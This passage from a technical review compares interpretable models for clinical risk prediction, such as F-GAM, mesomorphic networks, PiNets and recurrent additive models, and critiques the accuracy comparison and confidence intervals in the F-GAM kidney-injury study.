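With τ = 0.3, coefficients of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6, −0.2 and 0. During training, the layer sets τ so that the sum of the absolute coefficients, averaged over the training cases, stays below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, the model can keep many features in some contexts and none in others.

Thompson and colleagues used this to predict a home's energy consumption from 25 temperature, humidity and weather readings, with the time and date as context. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the median share of readings with a non-zero coefficient was 0%. They explain that little happens in the house at night, so the indoor sensors provide no useful information. In a clinical model, such output would be easier to read than ninety small weights, although a zero, like a low weight in F-GAM, would not prove that a signal is irrelevant.

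The same layer can also constrain the signs of coefficients. In a model of Beijing house prices, with location as the context, Thompson and colleagues required the coefficients for having an elevator and for renovation to be non-negative at every location. A similar constraint in F-GAM would prevent a negative weight from turning a signal's curve upside down, which might be sensible when the signal's direction of harm is well established.

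Another way to make varying coefficients easier to read is to separate what patients share from what differs between them. *Patient-Specific Models of Treatment Effects Explain Heterogeneity in Tuberculosis* (2024) applies contextualized machine learning, a line of work that grew out of CENs, to treatments X, patient context C and mortality. Its logistic regression has three parts:

log-odds = μ(C) + [β + β(C)] · X

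The term μ(C) corresponds to F-GAM's baseline term. The coefficients β are the same for all patients, and β(C) is each patient's departure from them. This makes it easy to see which treatments have effects that vary with context. However, the formula alone does not determine how an effect is divided between β and β(C), because adding 0.3 to β and subtracting 0.3 from β(C) for every patient changes no prediction. The modeller needs a convention, such as requiring β(C) to average zero over the patients, before β can be interpreted as the average effect in the model.

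### When the weighted features also set the weights

All these designs require someone to divide the inputs into context and features. Thompson and colleagues note that there are no definitive rules for this, but suggest treating an input as a feature to be weighted if its exact effect matters, and as context if its effect is secondary or if it seems likely to change how the other inputs work.

Interpretable mesomorphic networks make no such division. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, feed all the features into a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another model. The other model is linear and uses the same features:

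log-odds = w_0(x) + w_1(x) x_1 + ... + w_D(x) x_D

"Mesomorphic" here describes a model that is both deep and linear. During training, an L1 penalty encourages the hypernetwork to generate small weights, few of them nonzero. F-GAM has no such penalty.

A mesomorphic network needs no shape curves, because the weight on a feature can depend on the feature itself. For example, the weight w_1(x) = x_1 turns the first term into the curve x_1². Signals can also interact, since the weight on heart rate can depend on blood pressure. The weight on blood pressure can depend on both the pressure and the patient's history, so the network can represent the danger threshold that moves with hypertension, which a single F-GAM product cannot.

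The drawback of this flexibility is that the weights can change when a signal changes. In F-GAM, a doctor can follow a patient's scaled heart-rate curve from 100 to 110 beats per minute. In a mesomorphic network, the new heart rate produces new weights for every feature, so the linear model for a patient at 100 beats per minute may not give the right prediction for the same patient at 110.

Kadra and colleagues measure a feature's impact by its contribution, w_m(x) x_m. They standardise the features, so a value of zero is average. The contribution is therefore how much the log-odds would change if the feature moved from its average to its actual value with all the weights held fixed, although in the model the weights would usually change too.

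The hypernetwork has so much freedom that many sets of weights give the same prediction. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* that the L1 penalty can make the choice among them worse by pushing most of the prediction into a single weight or the intercept. They add a second penalty, which is large when a case's weights do not also work for nearby cases. For each training case, the method picks other cases with the same outcome and creates artificial cases at random points on the lines between them. It then applies the original case's weights to the artificial cases and penalises the squared difference between the results and the full model's output.

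*HyConEx* (Marszalek, Movsum-zada et al., 2025) restricts the weights so that they can produce counterfactual examples, which show how an input would have to change for the model to put it in a different class. Its hypernetwork outputs one row of weights per class, as mesomorphic networks do when there are several classes. Subtracting the row for another class from the input has to give the counterfactual example for that class, so the same numbers serve as both coefficients and a suggested change. Training favors examples that the model assigns to the new class, that lie close to the original, and that resemble real members of the class. None of the loss terms keeps a static attribute fixed, so the suggested change for a surgical patient could include being younger.

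### What the weights multiply

The weights in a mesomorphic network are interpretable only if its features are, which is a problem for raw signals such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *ECG-IMN* (Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues, 2026) generates a weight for every voltage in a twelve-lead ECG. A ten-second recording at 500 samples per second has 5,000 voltages per lead, so it has 60,000 weights in total. The model multiplies each voltage by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant.

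The hypernetwork first compresses the recording in time with three blocks of convolutions, which are filters that slide along the trace. A second part, the transition decoder, then expands the result step by step to one weight per original sample. An L1 penalty discourages large weights. Because 60,000 contributions are too many to read individually, Thambawita and colleagues add them up over windows of, for example, half a second. Contributions that flip sign from sample to sample mostly cancel in these sums, so sustained patterns stand out.

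The contributions still need careful interpretation because Thambawita and colleagues standardise each lead within each recording, so the weights multiply the voltage's distance from that lead's average. A stretch of the trace exactly at the average contributes nothing, even if its weights are large and a cardiologist might find its flatness informative.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, separate the input that sets the weights from the features that the weights multiply. In their pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets, an encoder and a decoder turn an input x into coefficients π(x). In the last step, the model multiplies the coefficients by features z that the user has chosen, and adds the products:

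output = a + b [π_1(x) z_1 + ... + π_D(x) z_D]

Here a and b are constants. The input and the features can be the same, overlap or have nothing in common. For instance, a hospital could feed a scan into the encoder and multiply a short list of measurements by the coefficients. Lobet and Chiaromonte call an explanation aligned if the coefficients are part of the model itself, directly produce the prediction through a simple operation, and apply to features that people fully understand.

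An aligned explanation can still be useless. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect triangles in artificial images, using the pixels as features. One version, with a very simple decoder that ignored spatial layout, classified the images accurately, but its pixel weights did not mark the triangles. Apparently the encoder had already classified the image, and the weights encoded the result. With a decoder that preserved the layout, the weights did mark the triangles.

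When Thambawita and colleagues removed the heart-trace model's transition decoder, its predictions became barely better than guesses. This result and PiNet's both suggest that the part that produces the weights has to suit the structure of the data. Low accuracy revealed the problem in the heart-trace model, but checking accuracy alone would have missed the fault in PiNet.

An average of several PiNets is easier to interpret than an average of several F-GAMs. This is a practical advantage because averaging the outputs of several networks often improves accuracy. PiNets all multiply the same features, so their coefficients can be averaged and the result is another PiNet. Two F-GAMs trained on the same data will usually have different heart-rate curves, so their average has two curves and two weights for heart rate, and a reader can no longer summarise the signal's contribution with one weight.

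Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed self-explaining neural networks in 2018. These networks learn the features as well as the coefficients. One part turns the input into a list of "concepts", another outputs a coefficient for each concept, and the model combines the two. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that this amounts to two black boxes. An ordinary network already learns features and adds them with fixed weights in its last layer. On their account, the self-explaining design keeps these opaque features and adds opaque coefficients, so they doubt that a reader gains anything.

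This objection is convincing when nobody can tell what a concept stands for, because a doctor learns nothing from a contribution of 0.8 by concept number 3. But F-GAM also learns both its features and its weights, so the number of learned parts cannot be the problem. Anyone can plot an F-GAM curve, whereas a concept may depend on the whole input.

Two other descriptions of self-explaining networks suggest a partial defence. Marszalek and colleagues describe the networks as enforcing local linearity and stability, which limits how erratically the coefficients can vary. Kadra and colleagues mention that the networks learn prototypes, and these typical examples of a concept could help a reader work out its meaning. Neither property ensures that a person would recognise what a concept means. For surgical data, where heart rate and drug doses already have names, there seems little reason to replace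 them with learned concepts. The case for learned concepts is stronger for images, where a single pixel means very little.

Spline terms fall between raw features and learned curves. A spline is a smooth curve built from a few fixed pieces, and a model can give each piece its own coefficient. Thompson and colleagues used spline terms in a contextual lasso to predict how far Parkinson's disease had progressed in 42 people. The inputs were 16 vocal characteristics from voice recordings, with age and sex as context. Each characteristic had five spline terms, which the model kept or dropped together.

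In F-GAM's terms, this gives each signal five curves, fixed in advance, and five weights. The shape of the combined curve can therefore change with context, which a single F-GAM product does not allow. For women aged 70, the curve for one measure of turbulent noise in speech was flat at zero. At 75 it was concave, and at 80 it was more strongly curved and negative.

The example is better evidence of what the design can express than of how Parkinson's disease develops. With only 42 people in the data, age and sex nearly identify individuals, and a curve for women of 75 may be based on one or two patients. Thompson and colleagues also split the 5,875 recordings at random, apparently without keeping each person's recordings together, so the network could identify patients in the test data from their recordings in the training data.

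### Fitting a model to similar cases

A model can also get its coefficients without a weight network, by fitting a small regression to cases that resemble the new one. Local regression does this, but it fails with dozens of attributes. Newer methods avoid this problem by learning how to measure similarity. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) weights the training cases by how similar they are to the new case in ways that matter for the outcome, then fits a lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, to the weighted data. Grouping the fitted coefficient lists afterwards gives an overview like the one a CEN dictionary provides from the start.

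Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, take the measure of similarity from a tabular foundation model. This is a large pre-trained network that takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts further rows without any training on that table. Their method, TICL3, works in four steps:

1. The foundation model computes a predicted probability and an internal representation for every training row. It makes these predictions without access to the row's own label.
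2. The method fits one shared linear model to the predicted probabilities of all the rows.
3. For a new case, it finds the 400 training rows with the most similar representations and fits a second linear model to the errors that the shared model makes on them. More similar rows count for more.
4. It adds the two sets of coefficients and uses the sum to make the prediction.

Both linear models have penalties that shrink the coefficients and set some to zero. The similarity measure runs from −1 to 1, and in the main configuration a row that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. Because the linear models approximate probabilities rather than log-odds, their sum can fall below 0 or above 1. The method then clips the sum to this range and rescales all the class scores to add up to 1. The contributions add up exactly to the score before this correction, but not to the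 final probability.

Eisenberg and colleagues state that the coefficients do not show how a feature affected the representation, the choice of similar rows or the fitted coefficients themselves. A feature with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced the prediction by affecting which rows counted as similar. A small change in the new case can also replace some of the 400 rows and abruptly change the explanation.

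A faster variant fits linear models around selected training cases in advance and blends them for each new case, much as a CEN blends its dictionary. On real data, the blended coefficients for the predicted class were all zero in 43.8% of cases. Those predictions depended entirely on which models the method blended and on their intercepts, so the readable coefficients explained nothing. Eisenberg and colleagues attribute this to a stronger penalty and the lack of a shared model, and they do not recommend the variant as an explanation method. F-GAM could in principle have the same problem if all its weights were close to zero and the baseline term determined the prediction.

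The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What sets the weights | Limits on the weights | What the weights multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-GAM | Static attributes | None | One learned curve per signal |
| CEN, unrestricted | Context, such as an image or text | None required | Readable attributes |
| CEN with a dictionary | Context, such as an image or text | Averages of a few shared sparse models | Readable attributes |
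| Contextual regression network | Position on one context scale | One linear model per context | Chosen features |
| Contextual lasso | Chosen context features | Limit on average total size; many zeros | Chosen features or spline terms |
| Mesomorphic network | All features | L1 penalty | The same features |
| ECG-IMN | The whole heart trace | L1 penalty | Every voltage in the trace |
| PiNet | Any input | Structure of the decoder | Features the user chooses |
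| Self-explaining network | The whole input | Stability requirement | Learned concepts |
| TICL3 | Similar training cases | Penalties on a shared and a local model | Columns of the table |

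## Signals that unfold over time

Each F-GAM shape curve takes a single number rather than a sequence of readings, so Cui and colleagues reduced most monitored signals to their mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum over the entire surgery. For some signals they added the fraction of the surgery spent beyond certain cutoffs, and for drugs they used the total dose. Each summary has its own curve and weight.

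These summaries discard the order of events. Suppose one patient's mean arterial pressure, recorded at five evenly spaced times, is 80, 75, 70, 60 and 55 mmHg, and another's readings are the same in reverse. Both patients have a mean of 68, a minimum of 55 and the same fraction of time below every cutoff. F-GAM therefore cannot distinguish them by blood pressure, although one patient's pressure is falling at the end of surgery and the other's has recovered.

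How much the order of measurements matters seems to depend on the outcome. Rahman, Chang and Rubin (2021), in *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, predicted which intensive-care patients would soon need drugs, fluids or blood to support their circulation. Four of their five sequence models outperformed boosted trees that used only summaries, such as each signal's maximum, mean and last value. But sequences gave no clear advantage in predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Their explanation is that doctors intervene largely because of trends, such as falling blood pressure, whereas a lot can happen between a patient's second day and last day. Cui and colleagues did not compare summaries with sequences for kidney injury.

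### Incomplete summaries during surgery

Cui and colleagues suggest showing doctors the patient's curves in real time, so that someone who answers a high-risk alert can quickly see which signals contribute most. However, they calculated the summaries from completed operations, and the same summaries mean something different partway through an operation. If a patient's blood pressure has been below 65 mmHg for 30 minutes of the first hour of a four-hour operation, the fraction of time below 65 is 50% at that point, but it will fall to 12.5% by the end if pressure stays above 65 from then on. At one hour, F-GAM would treat this patient like someone who spent half of an entire operation at low pressure.

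Drug totals have a similar problem because they all start at zero. In the kidney-injury model, phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, contributes less to the predicted risk as its total dose rises from 0 to 100 micrograms per kilogram. Cui and colleagues suggest that some patients who received little or none needed a stronger drug straight away. A total of zero at the start of an operation isn't evidence of that need, but the model would still add the higher contribution.

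A maximum can rise during an operation but never fall. After a brief spike to 110 beats per minute, the maximum heart rate stays at 110 or above, even if the heart rate has since been 70 for hours. The curve can show a doctor what a new peak would add to the predicted risk, but no treatment can return the patient to a lower maximum.

Retraining on partial records would fix some of this. A modeller would cut off the record of each past operation at several times, calculate the summaries from the data available at each time, and pair them with the eventual outcome. All the partial records from one patient would have to go in either the training data or the test data, and each one from a long operation would need less weight to keep long operations from dominating. Cui and colleagues report no such training.

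The model would also need elapsed time as an input, since a maximum heart rate of 110 may mean something different after ten minutes than after five hours. If elapsed time were added as another signal, it would get its own curve but could not change the effect of maximum heart rate, because F-GAM's signals do not interact. It would have to go into the weight network alongside the static attributes, and the generated weights would then change during the operation.

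Summaries of a recent period avoid some of these problems. Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*, let the model learn how far back each summary should look. They calculated thirteen kinds of summary for each of 28 vital signs and laboratory values, including the slope and the share of time above a learned threshold. For a summary that looks back C hours from the time of prediction T, the measurement at hour t gets the weight

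sigmoid((t − T + C) / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the window ends. With T = 24, C = 6 and τ = 1, a measurement at hour 22 gets a weight of 0.98, one at hour 18 gets 0.5 and one at hour 14 gets 0.02. This smooth edge lets training adjust C by gradient descent, which a hard cut-off would not.

Johnson and colleagues put the summaries and eight static variables into a logistic regression, so the output is a readable sum. Falling blood pressure has the same coefficient at every age. But a modeller could use the same summaries as F-GAM's signals, with weights that depend on static attributes. A slope over the last hour would distinguish falling pressure from recovering pressure, and it would mean the same thing throughout most of an operation.

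### One recurrent network per signal

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Ordinary recurrent networks mix all the signals in this state. Zilker, Weinzierl and colleagues (2024), in *A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways*, prevent the mixing in PatWay-Net, a model that predicts admission to intensive care for patients with symptoms of sepsis. They multiply the network's parameters by tables of zeros and ones, which removes every connection between different signals. Each signal then has its own part of the state, and the last layer adds the parts up:

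log-odds = b + sum over static attributes of g_l(s_l) + sum over signals of h_j(history of x_j)

Each static attribute also has its own small network, g_l. This makes PatWay-Net easier to read than F-GAM in one respect, because age has its own curve instead of being part of a baseline term. But the model only adds the static attributes' contributions to the log-odds. If two patients have the same history of lactic acid measurements, lactic acid adds the same amount to their log-odds, even if one is 40 and the other 85.

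The signals' contributions are harder to plot than in F-GAM because they can depend on earlier values. If two patients both have a lactic acid level of 4 now, one up from 2 and the other down from 6, the contributions can differ, and no single curve shows this. Zilker and colleagues instead plot how the contribution changes from one value to the next and how it develops over a patient's stay. They can also let a chosen pair of signals interact by giving the pair its own part of the state.

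PatWay-Net's training suits predictions during a hospital stay because the loss adds up the prediction errors after the first step of each patient's record, after the first two steps, and so on to the end. F-GAM would need the same kind of training to make predictions during surgery.

Rahman and colleagues' Interpretable-RNN also keeps the signals apart, with a state consisting of one number per signal. The log-odds are a sum of these numbers multiplied by fixed output weights. Between measurements, each number decays towards a baseline μ:

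μ + (h − μ) e^(−γ)

Here h is the value just after the last measurement, and γ depends on the time since then. With h = 0.8, μ = 0 and γ = 0.7, the state falls to about 0.40, which halves the signal's contribution. In the model of circulatory support, the state for heart rate decays quickly, so old readings soon stop mattering.

The Interpretable-RNN treats age as a constant signal, and its model of hospital deaths treats sex, height and type of intensive care unit the same way. These inputs can raise or lower the total but cannot scale the contribution of a time-varying signal such as heart rate. The separation between signals is partly optional, since Rahman and colleagues note that the parameters for the baseline and the decay rate "can" be restricted to one signal each. Without that restriction, one signal could affect another's state, and the second signal's contribution would then no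 longer depend on that signal alone.

These models' risk curves are also less exact than F-GAM's. To produce a curve, they average a signal's contributions over time, plot the averages against the signal's values and smooth the result. A doctor cannot read the signal's contribution to a particular patient's risk from such a curve, but the model can output it directly.

*TNAM* (2026) uses a separate recurrent network for each variable. Unlike F-GAM, it also lets signals interact, through a module for pairs of variables. The module works in the frequency domain, describing each signal as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. Because a pair's contribution depends on the full history of both signals, an ordinary heat map cannot show it completely. The abstract describes both the networks and the module as ways to process time series and does not mention static attributes.

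### Weights on individual measurements

Attention offers another way to keep a readable sum. Tipirneni and Reddy (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformer for Sparse and Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time-Series*, treat a patient's record as a set of measurements, each with a time, a variable and a value. This avoids having to fill in missing readings or average them by the hour. In their interpretable version, I-STraTS, a transformer (a network that compares all the measurements with each other) assigns measurement i an attention weight α_i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The log-odds are

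b + v · d + sum over i of α_i (u · e_i)

where d holds the demographic variables, v and u are fixed coefficients, and e_i is a list of numbers that describes measurement i.

I-STraTS adds the contributions of demographic variables to those of the measurements. In Tipirneni and Reddy's example, the model predicted a 94% risk of death for an 85-year-old woman, based on 380 measurements from her first day in intensive care. Her age contributed 0.458, as it would for any other 85-year-old. Each measurement's attention weight depends on the other measurements but not on age or sex. I-STraTS therefore lets signals modify each other's effects, which F-GAM rules out, but does not let static attributes modify the effects of signals.

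The list e_i is the sum of one list for the variable, one for the value and one for the time, so u · e_i is a sum of three separate scores. The same small network processes the values of all the variables. Before the attention weight is applied, a standardised value of 2 therefore adds the same score for lactate as for platelet count, even though lactate is a bad sign when high and platelet count when low. The attention weights have to account for this difference between variables, which is much of what the shape curves do in F-GAM. A reader cannot plot the attention weights against one signal, however, because they depend on all the measurements.

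RETAIN, an earlier model, uses recurrent networks to generate two kinds of weight. One, α_j, applies to everything recorded at time j, and the other, β_jn, to variable n at that time. Kim, Kim and Park (2021), in *Interpretable Conditional Recurrent Neural Network for Weight Change Prediction*, adapted it to data from 17,867 users of a weight-loss app and added static attributes such as sex, height and initial weight. A changing variable contributes

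α_j β_jn w_n x_jn

to the predicted body weight, while a static attribute m contributes w_m x_m. Despite the word "conditional" in the title, the formulas only add the static attributes. To modulate the other variables, they would have to go into the networks that generate α and β.

Kim and colleagues' results also show that a model may learn weights that hardly vary. The average α was almost exactly 1/16 in each of the 16 weeks, and most of the average β values were close to 1 or −1. Since β cannot go beyond these limits, averages this close to them mean that nearly all users had almost the same weight, so for most variables β did little more than set a sign.

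Qin (2025), in *Robust Multi-Modal Forecasting*, likewise adds a list of numbers computed from static attributes to another computed from time series. The combined list gives the weights for a sum of fixed smooth curves, which is the forecast, so the forecast splits exactly into a static part and a time-series part. The time-series part does not split further into one part per series, because one recurrent network mixes them all. Qin tested the design only on synthetic data.

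### Static attributes that change the weights

AICare is more similar to F-GAM. Ma, Zhang and colleagues developed it in *Mortality Prediction with Adaptive Feature Importance Recalibration for Peritoneal Dialysis Patients* (2023) to predict at each clinic visit whether a dialysis patient would die within a year. It uses 16 signals, such as blood pressure and albumin (a blood protein), and four static attributes: age, sex, height and diabetes. A separate recurrent network for each signal turns its history into a list of numbers, f_n, and a linear layer turns the static attributes into another, f_0.

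AICare averages these 17 lists to get a summary of the patient, and compares the summary with each signal's list to get a score. The softmax function converts the 16 scores into positive weights α_n that add up to 1. The last layer is linear, so as long as each signal's list depends on that signal alone, the log-odds have the form

b + v · f_0 + sum over n of α_n (u · f_n)

This is a readable sum. Static attributes modulate the signals because they affect the summary and therefore every weight, but they supply only one of the 17 lists in the average. The weights also depend on all the signals, including the one being weighted.

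In one of Ma and colleagues' patients, albumin fell from 38 to 20.8 grams per litre, and AICare put 53.9% of the total weight on albumin, rising to 66.2% at her last visit. Her static attributes were the same at both visits, so the change in weight must have come from the signals. F-GAM would have given albumin the same weight at both visits, whereas in AICare, as in a mesomorphic network, a new value for one signal changes all the weights.

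Ma and colleagues weighted the signals with softmax to make predictions, but extracted their medical findings with sparsemax, a similar function that can set weights to exactly zero. Sparsemax makes the most important signals stand out but slightly reduces accuracy. The sparsemax weights do not explain the predictions made with softmax.

F-GAM's weights and PatWay-Net's separated signals would fit together in one formula. At time T during an operation, the model would compute

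log-odds = w_0(s) + sum over t of w_t(s) h_t(history of x_t up to T)

A model of time-varying signals that kept F-GAM's restrictions would set the weights from the static attributes alone, process each signal with a separate recurrent network, and sum the contributions. Each weight would stay the same throughout surgery. None of the models described here has this exact form.

### The temporal fusion transformer

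*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) introduced a network that forecasts future values of a series. Static attributes have far more influence in this network than in F-GAM, but the output is no longer a readable sum. One of the paper's motivating examples is that genetic information can affect how disease risk develops over time.

The network turns the static attributes into four lists of numbers, called context vectors. *Accelerated surrogate dynamics for dynamical, stochastic system evolution* (2026) lists their uses: one helps to select variables, two set the starting state of a recurrent network, and one enriches that network's output. The calculation then goes as follows:

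1. At each time step, a variable selection network gives every signal a weight. The weights depend on a context vector and on the current values of the signals.
2. The model transforms each signal separately, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them up to get one list of numbers for the time step.
3. A recurrent network processes these lists in order, starting from the state set by the static attributes.
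4. A static enrichment layer combines the output for each time step with the last context vector.
5. An attention layer combines information across time steps. A mask prevents any step from using information from later ones.
6. Further layers turn the result into forecasts, usually a middle estimate with an upper and a lower bound.

Up to step 2, the transformer resembles F-GAM. Both models pass each signal through its own function, give it a weight that depends partly on static attributes, and add the results. F-GAM uses this sum as the log-odds, while the transformer passes it through several more layers that mix the signals again.

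A selection weight of 0.3 on heart rate describes how much of heart rate goes into the later layers, not how much it adds to the forecast, because those layers mix the signals. Suppose the weighted values of heart rate and blood pressure are 0.6 and 0.9, and a unit in a later layer adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. Its output is 0.5, but it would be zero if either signal's value were zero. Since the whole 0.5 depends on each signal, the calculation itself gives no way to divide it between them.

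He and Chiang (2025), in *Simultaneous forecasting of vital sign trajectories in the ICU*, extended this design to forecast five vital signs at once. Their static inputs include demographic variables and 72 comorbidities, such as heart failure and diabetes. The model uses almost 19 hours of data to forecast about the next six hours. Heart failure could change which signals the model selects, how it processes their history and how it interprets each moment. The network could therefore learn a danger threshold that depends on whether a patient has hypertension, but a doctor could not find that threshold in any single part of the network.

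### Weights for different future periods

A signal may also matter more for the near future than for the distant future. Low blood pressure might indicate danger in the next few hours, for instance, while chronic kidney disease affects a patient's prospects for years. F-GAM predicts one outcome over one period, so it has only one weight per signal. The survival version of the CEN gives each signal a separate weight for each future interval.

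Al-Shedivat and colleagues build this version on a linear-chain conditional random field, which scores a whole sequence of labels at once. An interval's label is 1 if the event, such as death, has happened by then and 0 if it has not. With three intervals, the possible sequences are 111, 011, 001 and 000. For each interval k, the network generates coefficients θ_k(c) from the context c. The score of a sequence is the sum of θ_k(c) · x over all intervals labelled 1, where x holds the readable attributes.

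Suppose the three sums θ_k(c) · x are −1, 0.2 and −0.5. An event in the first interval has the sequence 111 and a score of −1.3. An event in the second interval has a score of −0.3, an event in the third has a score of −0.5, and the outcome with no event has a score of 0. The model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of all four, which gives probabilities of about 10%, 28%, 23% and 38%.

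The scores for an event in the first and second intervals differ only by θ_1(c) · x, so this sum is exactly the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In the example, the sum is −1, so the ratio is e^(−1), or about 0.37, which is 10.4% divided by 28.3%. A reader can split the sum into one contribution per attribute, as in a logistic regression, to see what makes the event more likely in one interval than in the next.

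The weights here vary over future intervals, but each attribute still has only one value, so a modeller with a stream of past readings must summarise it or move it into the context. A recurrent network could process the stream there, but this would hide the readings' effect inside the generated coefficients. The number of coefficients also grows quickly. With 90 signals and ten intervals, each patient would have 900.

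The probability that a patient dies within a week is harder to interpret than the comparison between neighbouring intervals. It is a sum of probabilities, each of which depends on the scores of all possible sequences. A large coefficient for blood pressure in the third interval therefore also changes the predicted probability of death in the first.

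## Accuracy compared with black-box models

The restrictions that make F-GAM readable also rule out patterns that a black-box model could learn. Cui and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that F-GAM nevertheless outperforms every model they compared it with, including a random forest and a deep neural network.

### The F-GAM study

The data cover 111,890 adults who had surgery with anaesthesia at one St Louis hospital between June 2012 and August 2016. Cui and colleagues defined kidney injury as a rise of more than 0.3 mg/dL or 50% in blood creatinine within 48 hours. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. They left out patients who were already on dialysis or had no creatinine measurement after surgery. Of the remaining 106,872 patients, 6,472 (6.1%) had kidney injury.

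Respiratory failure meant more than 48 hours on a ventilator after surgery, or going back on one within 48 hours. It is rare outside intensive care, so the analysis included only patients admitted to intensive care. Further exclusions, including patients who died within 48 hours, left 15,624 patients. Of these, 489 (3.1%) had respiratory failure.

Patients were randomly split into training (70%), tuning (10%) and test (20%) sets. Three of the seven competing models are additive: logistic regression, boosted stumps (a sum of trees with one split each) and deep embedding logistic regression, the fixed-weight predecessor of F-GAM. The others are a single decision tree, a random forest (an average of many trees), a support vector machine and a deep network. The table gives each score with its published 95% confidence interval.

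| Model | Kidney injury, AUROC | Kidney injury, AUPRC | Respiratory failure, AUROC | Respiratory failure, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-GAM | 0.824 (0.813–0.842) | 0.264 (0.258–0.282) | 0.718 (0.659–0.777) | 0.106 (0.091–0.134) |
| Random forest | 0.820 (0.806–0.835) | 0.253 (0.243–0.266) | 0.718 (0.658–0.777) | 0.085 (0.068–0.102) |
| Boosted stumps | 0.803 (0.788–0.818) | 0.253 (0.242–0.265) | 0.713 (0.654–0.773) | 0.084 (0.070–0.105) |
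| Deep embedding logistic regression | 0.800 (0.786–0.815) | 0.235 (0.225–0.247) | 0.708 (0.648–0.768) | 0.083 (0.066–0.099) |
| Logistic regression | 0.794 (0.783–0.813) | 0.221 (0.212–0.233) | 0.650 (0.052–0.712) | 0.073 (0.058–0.088) |
| Support vector machine | 0.794 (0.779–0.809) | 0.215 (0.205–0.226) | 0.698 (0.638–0.758) | 0.094 (0.076–0.113) |
| Deep network | 0.787 (0.772–0.802) | 0.216 (0.206–0.227) | 0.698 (0.638–0.758) | 0.084 (0.072–0.109) |
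| Decision tree | 0.580 (0.563–0.597) | 0.137 (0.130–0.145) | 0.535 (0.474–0.595) | 0.043 (0.033–0.053) |

F-GAM has the highest score in three columns and ties with the random forest in the fourth. Its AUPRC is 4.3 times what guessing would achieve for kidney injury and 3.4 times for respiratory failure. But its AUROC for kidney injury is only 0.004 higher than the random forest's.

### How certain the ranking is

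The intervals come from a formula by Hanley and McNeil for the standard error of an AUROC. With A for the AUROC, n_1 for the number of test patients with the complication and n_0 for the number without it, the squared standard error is

[A(1 − A) + (n_1 − 1)(Q_1 − A²) + (n_0 − 1)(Q_2 − A²)] / (n_1 n_0)

where Q_1 = A / (2 − A) and Q_2 = 2A² / (1 + A). When the complication is rare, the result depends mostly on n_1. The kidney-injury test set contains about 1,290 affected patients, which gives a margin of roughly 0.014 on either side of the estimate. The respiratory-failure test set contains only about 98, and the margin is roughly 0.06.

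For kidney injury, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.0074. If the models were tested on separate patients, the difference between two AUROCs would have a standard error of about 0.0105. F-GAM's lead of 0.024 over deep embedding logistic regression is 2.3 times that standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test patients. Its lead of 0.004 over the random forest is only 0.4 times the same standard error.

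This calculation is somewhat too cautious because all the models made predictions for the same patients, so their errors are partly correlated. A paired test would account for this, but Cui and colleagues do not report one. Even with such a test, the 0.004 lead would be significant only if the correlation between the two AUROC estimates exceeded about 0.96, which seems unlikely for two such different models.

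For respiratory failure, the data give little evidence that the models differ in accuracy. F-GAM's lead of 0.010 over the fixed-weight model is far smaller than the margin of error. Even its lead of 0.068 over logistic regression is only about 1.6 standard errors by the cautious calculation, although a paired test might confirm it.

F-GAM's lead in AUPRC looks more convincing, but the published intervals appear too narrow. Their widths almost exactly match those from Hanley and McNeil's formula with the AUPRC inserted, although that formula is meant for the AUROC. A common rough alternative, which treats the AUPRC as a proportion among the affected patients, gives F-GAM an interval of about 0.24 to 0.29 for kidney injury and 0.05 to 0.17 for respiratory failure. The respiratory failure interval contains the score of every other model except the decision tree.

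The published intervals also contain errors. The lower limit of 0.052 for logistic regression must be a misprint, since the formula gives about 0.59. The formula centres each interval on the model's score, but F-GAM's interval for kidney injury is centred on 0.828, while its score is 0.824. Perhaps the scores and limits come from different training runs. Neither problem changes the ranking much.

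None of these intervals accounts for random variation in training. A neural network's accuracy varies with its random starting values, and all the scores come from one random split of the data. The study includes no split by date and no test at a second hospital, either of which would have shown whether the accuracy persists when patients and practice change.

### The choice of competitors

The deep network scored 0.787 for kidney injury, slightly below logistic regression. A deep network can represent any logistic regression, and this one had about 75,000 patients to learn from, so it should at least have matched the simpler model. Cui and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, which persisted despite standard countermeasures. Better tuning might have fixed this, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a good deep network would predict kidney injury.

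The random forest is a stronger competitor, but the study omits boosted trees with several splits each, which are usually the favourite for tabular data. Boosting adds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Trees need more than one split to capture interactions between inputs, so boosted stumps, which have one split each, produce an additive model.

Results from other data suggest that this omission matters. Kadra and colleagues compared their mesomorphic networks, which generate a new linear model for every case, with many standard methods. At default settings, CatBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, had a higher AUROC than a random forest on all eleven of their two-class datasets with more than 30,000 rows. The median lead was 0.011. A similar lead on the kidney-injury data would put boosted trees at about 0.831, above F-GAM. This is only a rough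 guide, because none of the eleven datasets contains surgical records, but any lead over the random forest greater than 0.004 would put boosted trees ahead of F-GAM.

### The missing ablation

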